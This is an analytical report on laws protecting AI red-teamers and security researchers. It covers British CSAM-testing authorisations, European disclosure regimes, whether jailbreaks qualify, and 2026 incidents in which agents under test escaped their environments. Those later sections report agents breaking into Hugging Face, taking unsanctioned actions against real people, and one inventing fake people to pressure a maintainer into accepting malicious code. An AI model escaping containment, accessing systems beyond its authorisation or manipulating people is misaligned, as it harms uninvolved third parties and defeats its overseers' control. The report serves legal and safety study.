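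The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that in January 2026 a committee of the parliament also decided to question the Scottish and UK governments about the testing powers. Much of the criminal law involved is a Scottish responsibility, but UK ministers can make regulations after consulting Scottish ministers, without needing their consent.

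Hanson promised "rigorous oversight" and mandatory safeguards. The government also said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to design ways to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after the researchers' wellbeing. Section 111 includes none of these commitments and provides only that the regulations "may" impose conditions.

### Defences for investigators, intelligence officers and Ofcom

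Section 72 of the Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a program or service made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. Previously, a person could lawfully possess a model trained to produce such images as long as they did not use it. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet.

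According to the factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, not ordinary AI developers. But a red-teamer might do something similar to test how easily someone could strip the safeguards from a downloadable model. If she retrained a copy until it produced illegal images, she would have made an image-generator.

The new offence has its own defences. One protects members of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ who act for their agency's work. Another protects the communications regulator Ofcom, its staff and anyone who helps it with its online safety functions. A third protects anyone who proves that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world.

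The crime-prevention defence does not mention the police, so a charity's analyst who keeps an image-generator to identify its maker can use the defence just as a detective can. A detective who keeps one out of curiosity cannot. This is one of the more useful features of British law for AI testers, because it shows that Parliament was willing to protect people based on their purpose rather than their official position.

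This defence is also easier to prove than the older one for making indecent images, because the defendant has to prove only the purpose of the act, not that it was necessary. Even without a minister's authorisation, the red-teamer who retrained the model could argue that she did so to prevent crime. But the defence covers only the image-generator. If she then ran the model and it produced an indecent image, she would need to prove necessity under the 1978 Act or have an authorisation under section 111.

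| Question | Authorised testing (section 111) | Crime prevention (section 72) | Intelligence agencies and Ofcom (section 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | People whom a minister authorises | Anyone | Members of the three agencies; Ofcom and people who assist it |
| For what purpose? | Finding out whether technology can create the listed material | Preventing, detecting or investigating crime; criminal proceedings | The agency's work, or Ofcom's online safety functions |
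| Which laws does it lift? | Listed offences involving illegal sexual material | The image-generator offence | The image-generator offence |
| What stays forbidden? | All unlisted offences; anything that the regulations exclude | Making illegal images with the generator, unless another defence applies | The same |
| Who checks? | The minister beforehand; a court if prosecutors bring a charge | A court, after a charge | A court, after a charge |

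The main advantage of an authorisation is that the tester gets it before the test. Under the crime-prevention defence, a court would judge her purpose only after prosecutors had charged her. If the regulations made the authorisation enough to prove the defence, police would have little reason to arrest an authorised tester.

Section 72 of the Act had still not taken effect by August 2026. Section 112 already lists the image-generator offence, so ministers can prepare regulations creating a defence before the offence takes effect. Testers would benefit if the offence and the defence took effect together, because if section 72 came first, a red-teamer who had retrained a model would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence until the regulations were ready.

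### Should testing be compulsory?

The testing defence allows developers to test their models but does not require them to, so a company that suspects its model would do badly can choose not to apply. The NSPCC, a large British children's charity, welcomed the plan in November 2025 but asked for a mandatory duty on developers to test. The Internet Watch Foundation was more positive, and its chief executive said the announcement could be "a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release.

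The NSPCC has a good point, because the companies most willing to seek an authorisation probably already take the problem seriously. Even so, the defence has to come before any duty to test, because without it the duty would require companies to risk committing a crime.

Ministers have not accepted the demand. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked how a legal requirement to test would affect AI-generated CSAM. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, replied in February that "no option is off the table" but made no commitment (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government has since opposed compulsory testing in general more openly. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to require independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain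 could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

Reynolds was talking about frontier models in general, and his argument seems weaker for CSAM. Almost every government bans the material, so a foreign developer would find it awkward to leave the British market over a duty to check for it. Many image generators are small models that anyone can download, and a duty on large companies would not reach people who adapt them at home.

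### The United States: one state's carve-out and a proposal for Congress

American federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child, and as of 2025 it had no specific protection for AI testers. It does have a narrow defence to a charge of possession, for defendants who had fewer than three images, let no one but the police see them, and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

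That might protect a tester who stumbles on one illegal image and stops. It would not protect someone measuring whether a filter fails once in ten attempts or once in a thousand, because she would have to keep going after the first failures. She also could not show the images to the engineer who has to fix the filter.

US and British law also differ on images that depict no real child, because the US Constitution protects some speech that British law can ban. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that one American ruling on AI-made images would not stand in Britain. Testers cannot rely much on this difference, because they usually cannot tell whether a generated face belongs to a real child whose photographs were in the training data.

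Arkansas's own law on AI-made abuse images includes an exception for testing. The exception is a useful precedent for other states, but it cannot stop a federal prosecutor from charging a tester in Arkansas, or another state from doing so if the model runs on a server in that state.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, has proposed that Congress protect good-faith red-teaming for CSAM. A federal statute could solve the problem that Arkansas cannot. The Justice Department could also publish a non-prosecution policy, as it did for hacking, without waiting for Congress. But this would have the same weaknesses as the hacking policy, and a company might hesitate to rely on it when deciding whether to let its staff make illegal images.

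One objection is that collectors of abuse images would claim to be testers. This worry is much stronger for CSAM than for ordinary jailbreaks, because making and keeping the image is itself the harm, and a collector may never do anything else that exposes his purpose. If Congress adopted a simple good-faith test, defendants would probably claim good faith often, although most would struggle to produce a test plan, a log or a report to the developer.

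Britain's requirement of prior authorisation largely answers this objection, since a collector either has the minister's permission or does not. It also excludes uninvited researchers who find a flaw by chance or distrust the government. That would be a serious loss for most AI tests, but it seems acceptable for CSAM, where few people should be doing the work at all.

Another objection is that a careless company whose product made abuse images for the public might use the protection as cover, by calling its own collection of such images test results. Congress could prevent this by protecting only the test, so that a company that found a flaw and released the model anyway would still be liable for the release. A harder problem is that the images may resemble real children, who are harmed again if the images leak. Strict limits on how many images testers make, how long they keep them and who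 sees them would reduce that risk but not remove it.

American law matters to British testers too. If a charity in Cambridge tested a chatbot that runs on servers in Virginia, a British authorisation would give the charity no defence under US federal law, and the American developer might have to report the charity's account to the authorities. The charity could reduce this risk if the developer supplied a copy of the model to run in Britain.

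### Hacking, contracts and weapons tests

Even in Britain, an authorised tester would have a defence only to the listed offences. Suppose a developer bans a charity's account halfway through an authorised test, and the charity's analyst opens another one to finish. Section 111 would protect her if the model then produced an illegal image, but it would not prevent the developer from closing the new account or suing her for breaking its terms of service. The section also does not oblige any developer to give a tester access.

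The list also doesn't cover weapons tests. A British researcher who gets a chatbot to write bomb-making instructions may commit an offence under the Terrorism Act 2000 if she keeps them, because they are likely to be useful to a terrorist. She could plead a reasonable excuse, but a minister can't authorise her test beforehand under section 111.

Ministers can change the list by regulations, again with the approval of both Houses. On a literal reading, they might be able to add the terrorism offence, because section 111 defines prohibited material as anything that can give rise to a listed offence. But the government told Parliament that it needed the power to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. It would be hard to justify using the power for bomb-making instructions on that basis, so new legislation would be safer.

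The section is even less suited to hacking offences, because it concerns technology that creates illegal material. A tester who gets into another customer's files has accessed part of a computer without permission, whatever the files contain. Protecting her would require a change to the Computer Misuse Act, which security researchers have sought for years.

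## National laws that protect security researchers

Belgium changed its law in 2023 to let people look for flaws in computer systems without the owner's permission, and Portugal followed in 2025. Latvia has drafted a similar law, and the British government has promised one. Researchers must follow strict rules to benefit from any of them.

A legislature can make protection depend on who the researcher is, why she does the work, how she does it or how it turns out. Suppose a student changes the number at the end of the web address for her invoice from an online shop and sees a stranger's invoice. Under a status test, her protection depends on whether she holds a professional qualification. Under a purpose test, it depends on whether she was trying to help. Under a conduct test, it depends on whether she stopped at one invoice and reported the flaw, and under an outcome test, on whether the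 shop's system was harmed. Most of these laws mix the tests, but each relies mainly on one or two.

### Belgium: limited steps and a fast report

The first version of Belgium's law protecting security researchers took effect on February 15, 2023. DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023) explained that anyone could use it, including employees of the organisation they were testing. A law of April 26, 2024 replaced it that October and, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), limited the protection to computer and telecommunications offences. As a result, a researcher who breaks into a building to reach a server can now be charged for the break-in.

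The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the government agency that receives the reports, sets out the main conditions. A researcher must:

- act without intent to defraud or cause harm;
- do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw and report it;
- send a short notice to both the organisation and the Centre within 24 hours of discovering the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours;
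- publish no details that identify the flaw or the organisation without the Centre's agreement.

If a small demonstration is enough, the researcher must not go further. The student could look at one stranger's invoice but could not download the rest to count the affected customers. She would have to store any personal data securely and delete it after the reporting procedure ends. If she lost it and this put people at risk, she would have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. The Centre also lists methods that it may consider disproportionate, including malicious software, phishing, password theft and attacks that overload a service.

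Within those limits, the protection is broad and can cover unauthorised access, exceeding authorised access, copying data, intercepting communications and possessing hacking tools. It applies even if the shop has not agreed to the test. If the shop has its own disclosure policy, the student can still choose the legal procedure, so the shop cannot remove her protection by writing a narrow policy. By contrast, HackerOne's safe harbour applies only to companies that adopt it.

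The deadlines are the harshest part. They run from when the researcher should reasonably have known of a potential flaw, allowing a reasonable time to check it. If the student confirmed the flaw on Friday evening and sent her first notice on Sunday, she would lose the protection, however careful she had been. Belgium could instead punish late reports with a small fine, and British ministers could do the same to AI testers who break the conditions of an authorisation.

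The Centre and prosecutors review whether a researcher has met the conditions, but only the judicial authorities can make a final decision, so she has no guarantee in advance. She does get a dated record of what she reported. The Centre also advises researchers to keep logs and to report before the organisation reacts or the police start investigating. These records and an early report help to distinguish her from a criminal who claims, once caught, that he was about to report the flaw.

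However, the law requires researchers to get a written agreement before they test the systems of the police, the intelligence services, the defence ministry, the courts, certain nuclear sites or the Centre itself. Some of these restrictions are easy to justify, but they mean that several bodies that enforce the law have exempted themselves from uninvited testing.

There is little evidence of how well the law works. The Centre publishes a "Wall of Fame" of its best reporters of flaws, and the government's news service, news.belgium.be (2024), announced a hacking event on government systems under the 2024 law. But researchers who attend a government event would run little legal risk even without the law. Better evidence would include how many uninvited researchers have reported flaws, and whether prosecutors have charged any who thought they had followed the rules.

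### Portugal and Germany: research in the public interest

Portugal published its law, Decree-Law 125/2025, on December 4, 2025. It took effect on April 3, 2026, according to Ciberia's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*, so prosecutors and courts have had little time to apply it.

The decree-law exempts certain acts from punishment because they serve the public interest in cybersecurity. The researcher's only aim must be to find flaws that she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She may not seek any financial benefit beyond her normal pay. *Cybersecurity law* (2025), by the Portuguese law firm VdA, describes the protected researchers as acting in good faith and on a non-profit basis. One of the firm's lawyers warns that applying the law may involve risks.

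Portugal also regulates the researcher's conduct. She may take only the steps needed to find the flaw, without disrupting the service or altering data, and must report it immediately to the owner and to the national cybersecurity centre. She must delete any data she obtained within ten days of the owner fixing the flaw. As in Belgium, she may not use phishing, steal passwords or overload a service.

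Under the rule on payment, a salaried university researcher clearly qualifies, but a freelancer who finds a flaw uninvited and then asks the company for a reward may not. Belgium similarly bars researchers from trying to sell their findings to an organisation unless it has agreed to a reward beforehand. This separates research from extortion fairly well, but it also means uninvited researchers mostly work unpaid.

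Germany came close to adopting a purpose test. In November 2024 its justice ministry published a draft under which access to a computer would not count as unauthorised if the researcher intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone who could deal with it, and if the access was necessary to find the flaw. The researcher could report the flaw to the system's operator, the manufacturer or the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency. The governing coalition collapsed the same month, and parliament never voted on the draft. The parties that formed the next government promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty.

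*Policy Pulse* reported in August 2026 that another German proposal, a draft reform of the intelligence services, would require the BSI to tell the foreign intelligence service about software flaws, including unfixed ones. Researchers might then hesitate to report a flaw that spies could use before the manufacturer fixes it. If a law protected only people who report to a government agency, these researchers would have to report despite their concern or go without legal protection. Legislators could avoid this by allowing the agency to use the reports only for fixing flaws.

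### Latvia: protection if nothing goes wrong

Latvia's defence ministry published its draft on July 29, 2026 and accepted comments until August 28. The draft would let people probe the systems of essential and important service providers and of critical infrastructure operators. They could access only the data needed to find a flaw, and take only the steps needed to identify, verify and report it.

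The draft also requires that the researcher not place a disproportionate burden on the system or endanger its security, data or continued operation. Suppose a researcher sends ten ordinary requests to a hospital's booking system, and the system is so old that it crashes. She meant well, and her requests would not have harmed a normal system, but she might lose her protection because she endangered the system's operation.

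*Policy Pulse* criticises the draft for making protection depend on results that researchers cannot fully control. The ministry's invitation to comment and its explanatory notes mention good faith, but the proposed rule does not. According to the notes, researchers should not take any action unless they are certain it is safe. *Policy Pulse* proposes adding intent to the rule and treating harm as evidence of wrongdoing that the researcher could rebut.

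The rules for police drivers in New York and Britain support this criticism, because an officer's liability depends on how the officer drove and not just on whether somebody was hurt. An outcome test would treat a volunteer who brings down a booking system more strictly than those rules treat a police officer who crashes a car.

Still, the hospital's patients would have missed their appointments whatever the researcher intended, and a criminal conviction would not compensate them. If the aim is to compensate people for harm, civil liability is the better tool, perhaps with insurance, as Australia does with its indemnity for undercover operations.

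The draft's legal effect is also uncertain, because it leaves Latvia's criminal law unchanged. According to the explanatory notes, access within the rules would not be "arbitrary", the word used in the criminal offence, but the notes do not bind prosecutors or courts. Researchers have recent reason to worry, because on June 29 the police opened criminal proceedings against Elvis Strazdiņš, a cybersecurity expert who had publicly analysed a data breach at Latvijas Valsts meži, the state forestry company.

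Two other parts of the Latvian proposal would help researchers. An organisation that receives a report would have to fix the flaw and notify the authorities. According to the notes, the organisation also could not use restrictive terms to limit researchers' statutory rights to disclose flaws.

### Britain: a promise and a much narrower plan

British security professionals have campaigned since at least 2020 for a legal defence under the Computer Misuse Act. Ministers have been sympathetic but slow to act. According to RUSI, a defence think tank, a 2023 government review led by Patrick Vallance recommended such a legal defence. In January 2025 Vallance, by then a minister, rejected amendments that would have created one, warning that they could "inadvertently create a loophole".

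The government changed course in December 2025, when the security minister, Jarvis, said in *Keynote address to FT Cyber Resilience Summit 2025* (2025) that it was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share flaws, as long as they meet certain safeguards. In February 2026 the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee that officials were developing a limited defence to section 1 of the Act, the basic offence of unauthorised access. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records his view that the defence would have to apply across the whole economy, not only to essential services.

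The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, put the reform in a National Security Bill. A few days later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only scanning, which means checking internet-connected systems for signs of known weaknesses. It would be open only to British nationals with an accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which awards chartered status to security professionals. Officials reportedly said that about 300 people held one, or roughly 0.4% of the industry's workforce.

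Even those 300 would be allowed to do little. A researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a flaw, so she could not check whether it was real or how serious it was, though system owners often want proof before they act on a report. She would also have to do the work herself rather than direct junior colleagues. According to The Record, the plans did not address whether a test by an AI agent would count as her own work. This matters for AI red-teamers, who often automate their tests.

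The government fears that criminals would exploit a broader defence. In Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026), Jarvis says any change must be proportionate, adapt to new techniques and leave the police able to act against cybercriminals. The Home Office told The Record it was still refining its proposal and would balance legitimate research against national security.

Critics reply that the plan would protect almost nobody. Companies such as Shodan and Censys already scan the internet continuously from outside Britain. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, warned that tying the defence to professional roles or certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Industry representatives also argue that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States have less restrictive rules and have not reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals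 as a result. This is only weak evidence against the government's fear, because the protections in those countries differ greatly. The American one, for example, is mainly the Justice Department's charging policy.

The government had not published the bill by late November 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that ministers were expected to introduce it in 2027. The reported limits may therefore change. The bill is separate from the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which is already law.

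The same reform would give the police a new power, the Cybercrime Risk Order, to restrict what suspects do, possibly before there is enough evidence to prosecute them. Breaking an order could lead to prison. In *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026), the National Crime Agency's Paul Foster supports the orders by citing the case of a hacker who targeted London's transport network, was 17 when arrested and twice breached his bail. Foster expects the orders in late 2027 or early 2028.

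A defence to a criminal charge would not necessarily stop the police from seeking one of these orders against a researcher they had mistaken for a criminal. In Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, the security consultant Simon Whittaker recalls the police coming to his door after his research was wrongly linked to the 2017 WannaCry attack. Researchers should at least be able to oppose an order using the same facts they could use to defend a charge.

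### Should protection depend on accreditation?

Accreditation has the advantage of being easy to check. A police officer can find out in minutes whether someone is on a list, but judging whether a test was proportionate may take an expert and a trial. Accreditation also reassures companies that the people probing their systems have some training.

The disadvantage of requiring accreditation is that it would exclude many people who find flaws, including students, hobbyists, academics, foreigners and staff of small companies that cannot afford it. Accreditation also does not show that a particular test was justified, since a chartered professional can still snoop on a former partner.

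The police exemptions give little support to a test based mainly on status. Britain's speed exemption, for example, depends on the purpose of the journey, not the driver's job. Canada requires a minister to designate undercover officers personally, but those officers are allowed to commit serious crimes. Similar vetting seems disproportionate for someone who checks whether a website runs outdated software. Vetting makes more sense when the act itself is dangerous, as with tests that may produce child sexual abuse material.

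British politicians and campaigners have suggested alternatives. The Conservative opposition asked ministers to review a defence for "ethical vulnerability research". It defined this as research that aims to find flaws and make important systems more resilient, where the researcher keeps the findings secure and shares them only with the people responsible for those systems. An amendment in a paper published by the UK Parliament would protect anyone who proves their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest.

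The public-interest version is the broadest and the easiest to adapt to new kinds of testing, but a researcher could not be sure in advance that a jury would agree with her. Belgium's rules set out more clearly when she must stop, whom she must inform and how quickly. They also address much of the British government's worry about criminals, because few criminals would send the authorities a full report of a break-in within three days. Britain could adopt the Belgian conditions and keep accreditation as optional evidence of a researcher's competence.

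### Would these laws cover a jailbreak?

| Question | Belgium | Portugal | Latvia (July 2026 draft) | Britain (plan reported in May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Anyone | Anyone who seeks no gain beyond normal pay | Anyone who tests the regulated organisations | Accredited British nationals |
| For what purpose? | Finding and reporting flaws | Improving security by disclosing flaws | Finding and reporting flaws | Finding flaws by scanning |
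| Which laws does it lift? | Listed computer, telecoms and secrecy offences | Certain cybercrime offences | None expressly; the criminal law is unchanged | The basic offence of unauthorised access |
| What stays forbidden? | Disproportionate steps, late reports, publication without consent | Disruption, altering data, keeping data too long | Endangering the system or its data | Anything after the flaw appears |
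| Who checks? | The Centre first, then prosecutors and courts | Prosecutors and courts | Prosecutors and courts | The accrediting council, then a court |
| Does it cover a jailbreak? | Possibly, if the chatbot runs in Belgium | Possibly | Rarely | No |

Legislators wrote these laws for people who access computer systems without permission. The laws therefore fit poorly when a tester uses her own account to get a chatbot to write instructions for a bomb, since she guesses no passwords and sees nobody else's data.

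A red-teamer may not need these laws to protect her against a hacking charge. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *FAQ on the legal vulnerability reporting procedure* says that researchers who commit no offence do not necessarily need the legal framework. Someone who only receives text from a chatbot she is allowed to use arguably commits none. But exceeding one's authorisation is also an offence in Belgium, and a developer could argue that its terms of service set the limits of that authorisation.

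English law may help developers more with this argument than American law does. In 1999 the House of Lords ruled on the case of an American Express employee who had looked up accounts not assigned to her. It held that permission to view some data did not extend to other data of the same kind. The employee had a valid login, like the police sergeant in *Van Buren*. A tester who tricks a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions or another customer's file would therefore run a real legal risk in Britain.

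If a red-teamer does need protection, it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. Belgium defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a product or service "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include actions that could harm a system's users or other people. A jailbreak that helps an attacker build a bomb arguably fits this definition. A loan chatbot that discriminates probably does not, because it treats people unfairly without anyone exploiting it. The US Justice Department's charging policy has much the same gap.

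The location requirement probably excludes more tests than the definition does. The Belgian procedure covers only systems in Belgium, and many popular chatbots run on servers elsewhere. A tester in Brussels could use it for a model running on a bank's own machines in Belgium, but not for one running in Virginia. If a Belgian shop's chatbot sends each question to an American developer, the tester might be protected when testing the shop's website but not when testing the model behind it.

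The Belgian conditions also suit ordinary security flaws better than jailbreaks. A tester can prove that a shop leaks data by viewing one stranger's invoice, but a single successful jailbreak proves much less, so the tester has to repeat the prompt. A prosecutor could call the repetitions unnecessary. The tester could reply that how often the model fails is part of the flaw, but no Belgian court appears to have decided the point. The Centre's warning against social engineering raises a smaller doubt because many jailbreaks work by persuasion, though the warning presumably refers to deceiving people, not software.

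Reporting would be more work too. If a jailbreak worked on models from five companies, the tester would have to notify each company and the Centre separately, and prove that she had met the deadlines. She could not publish the working prompt until the Centre agreed or 90 days had passed without a reply to her request.

Latvia's draft would cover few jailbreaks, because it applies only to organisations that the cybersecurity law regulates. These might include a hospital that runs a chatbot, but might not include a company that only makes chatbots. The explanatory notes also forbid researchers from using a flaw to verify its impact, and a tester can hardly confirm a jailbreak without using it. Britain's reported defence is for scanning, so it would not cover sending a jailbreak prompt.

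None of these measures appears to prevent a developer from closing the tester's account. They also do not make it lawful to possess material that is illegal in itself. Belgium's protection, for example, covers only the offences on its list.

Belgium could fairly easily fix part of the problem by widening its definition of a vulnerability to include harmful or discriminatory outputs, and by letting testers repeat a prompt as often as they need to measure how reliably it works. But it could not protect testers from foreign prosecutors when the chatbot runs abroad.

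## AI tests that harm outsiders: the incidents of 2026

Belgium's law is written for researchers who decide how many strangers' invoices to open. Someone who tests an AI agent may have much less control over what the agent does. In the summer of 2026, agents under test attacked companies and people whom their testers had not meant to involve. The models' developers had agreed to the tests but the victims had not, so the incidents help show where protection for authorised testing should stop.

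### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test when its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to Fortune (2026). A Hugging Face employee who helped analyse the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI only learned of the breach a week after it happened (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier warning signs. In May, agents used a piece of internal software to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised the same software and caused an outage.

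The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in the same month, though its agents did not escape. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

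AISI's security staff noticed suspicious traffic on July 28, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting real-world harm. It notified GitHub, where the agent had proposed the code, before publishing its findings. *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the publication date as August 4.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had entered real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one, a model attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic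 says it notified everyone affected.

Anthropic described Claude's actions as misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

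*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a similar incident in which a Google Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test, partly by guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

### Unauthorised access without intent

OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own machines, but only Hugging Face could authorise access to Hugging Face's machines, so the access was unauthorised. Whether it was also a crime depends mostly on what the people running the test intended and knew.

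The CFAA punishes people who intentionally access a computer, and the basic offence under the CMA requires them to know that the access is unauthorised. After *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an American court would probably treat the person running an agent, not the agent, as the one who gained access. But that person may not have known which computer the agent was entering.

A prosecutor could argue that an operator who told an agent to break into a computer should be liable even if the agent chose the wrong one. That argument seems weak if the operator reasonably believed that every available target was part of the test. Anthropic's incidents fit this description well, because Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and apparently believed this itself.

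The operator's position changes once it learns of the access. AISI stopped its agents soon after the alert. A laboratory that saw the same alert and let the agent continue to see what it would do next would struggle to deny that it intended the access. A safe harbour should therefore end at that point, even if the tester had been careful until then.

OpenAI's case is harder because of the earlier warning signs. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the nonprofit also relies on a state law that took effect in January. That law bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defence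 that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The January law stops OpenAI from blaming its agents but does not obviously prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The nonprofit seems to need the warning signs to prove that. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

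### The case against the test itself

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The suit focuses on OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in an environment with known weaknesses, which the state says made the attack foreseeable. This theory avoids the problem of intent because it depends less on whether anyone at OpenAI knew that an agent was inside Hugging Face.

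The suit also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also complained that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

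California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant and repayment of the money people lost. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though the court could count violations differently. An order restricting future tests would probably matter much more to OpenAI.

On August 3, Iowa's attorney general announced that 15 states were demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Their letter told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the hack (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Alabama is also investigating whether OpenAI broke its consumer protection laws.

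### Does the EU's research exemption cover an escaped agent?

The European Commission may soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic under the EU's AI Act. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that both companies had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but that the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc (2026) wrote on December 6, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission says it is still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

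The main legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research, testing and development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test.

An anonymous Commission official accepted that the AI Office would not police the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

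The Commission has two other arguments. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must manage serious risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, which would include the period before release. It has also said that the Act required OpenAI to report a May incident in which models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI did not report it.

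Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. The Act regulates products, so it relies on ideas such as placing a model on the market, which don't fit an escaped agent well. Scannell's reading seems closer to the exemption's wording, but the Commission's makes more sense as policy. Legislators can reasonably leave research alone while its risks stay inside the laboratory, but that reason no longer applies once an agent has broken into someone else's computer.

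The text of a safe harbour for testers should settle this question. For example, the safe harbour could cover what happens inside the test environment and on systems whose owners have agreed to the test, with different rules for everything else.

### Should the law protect a careful tester?

Suppose a university laboratory tests a hacking agent with the developer's permission. The laboratory believes the agent has no internet access, but a contractor has misconfigured the network. The agent guesses the password of a florist's online shop and deletes the orders for Saturday's weddings, which costs the florist $3,000.

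The argument for protecting the laboratory from prosecution is fairly strong. It meant no harm and took precautions, and its work may reveal behaviour that developers need to know about before releasing the model. Fear of prosecution could also make testers more secretive. AISI admitted publicly that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. Lawyers would probably advise a tester facing criminal charges against making such an admission.

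The argument against excusing the laboratory is that the florist had no say in the test and gets nothing from it directly. The laboratory chose to run a dangerous agent, and only the laboratory could have contained it. If the law excused every accident, testers would have less reason to pay for good monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes testimony to Congress that many leading companies appear to rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to the models.

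Protection from prosecution could therefore depend on how careful the tester was. A recklessness standard, like New York's for police drivers, would probably protect the florist's laboratory and might protect Anthropic over its incidents. OpenAI would have more to explain, because a court could ask who knew about the events of May and early July and why testing continued.

What counts as careful has also changed. AISI says that its combination of open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice. A tester could have defended that choice in early July 2026, but it would be much harder to defend now that every serious tester has had the chance to read about the incidents. The legal standard of care should follow current knowledge, because a list of precautions fixed in a statute would soon be out of date.

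Some US senators have pushed for both civil and criminal liability in such cases. Civil liability is easier to justify, because the florist has lost $3,000 whether the laboratory was reckless, careless or unlucky. Existing law may not help her. Her loss is below the usual threshold for a CFAA suit, and she would have to show that the laboratory accessed her shop intentionally. If she sued for negligence instead, she would have to prove what the laboratory did wrong, and nearly all the evidence would be on its computers.

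European product liability law may leave a similar gap. Gori notes that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether a company should only have to say that it did not want the harm, or whether a court should examine what the company did to prevent it.

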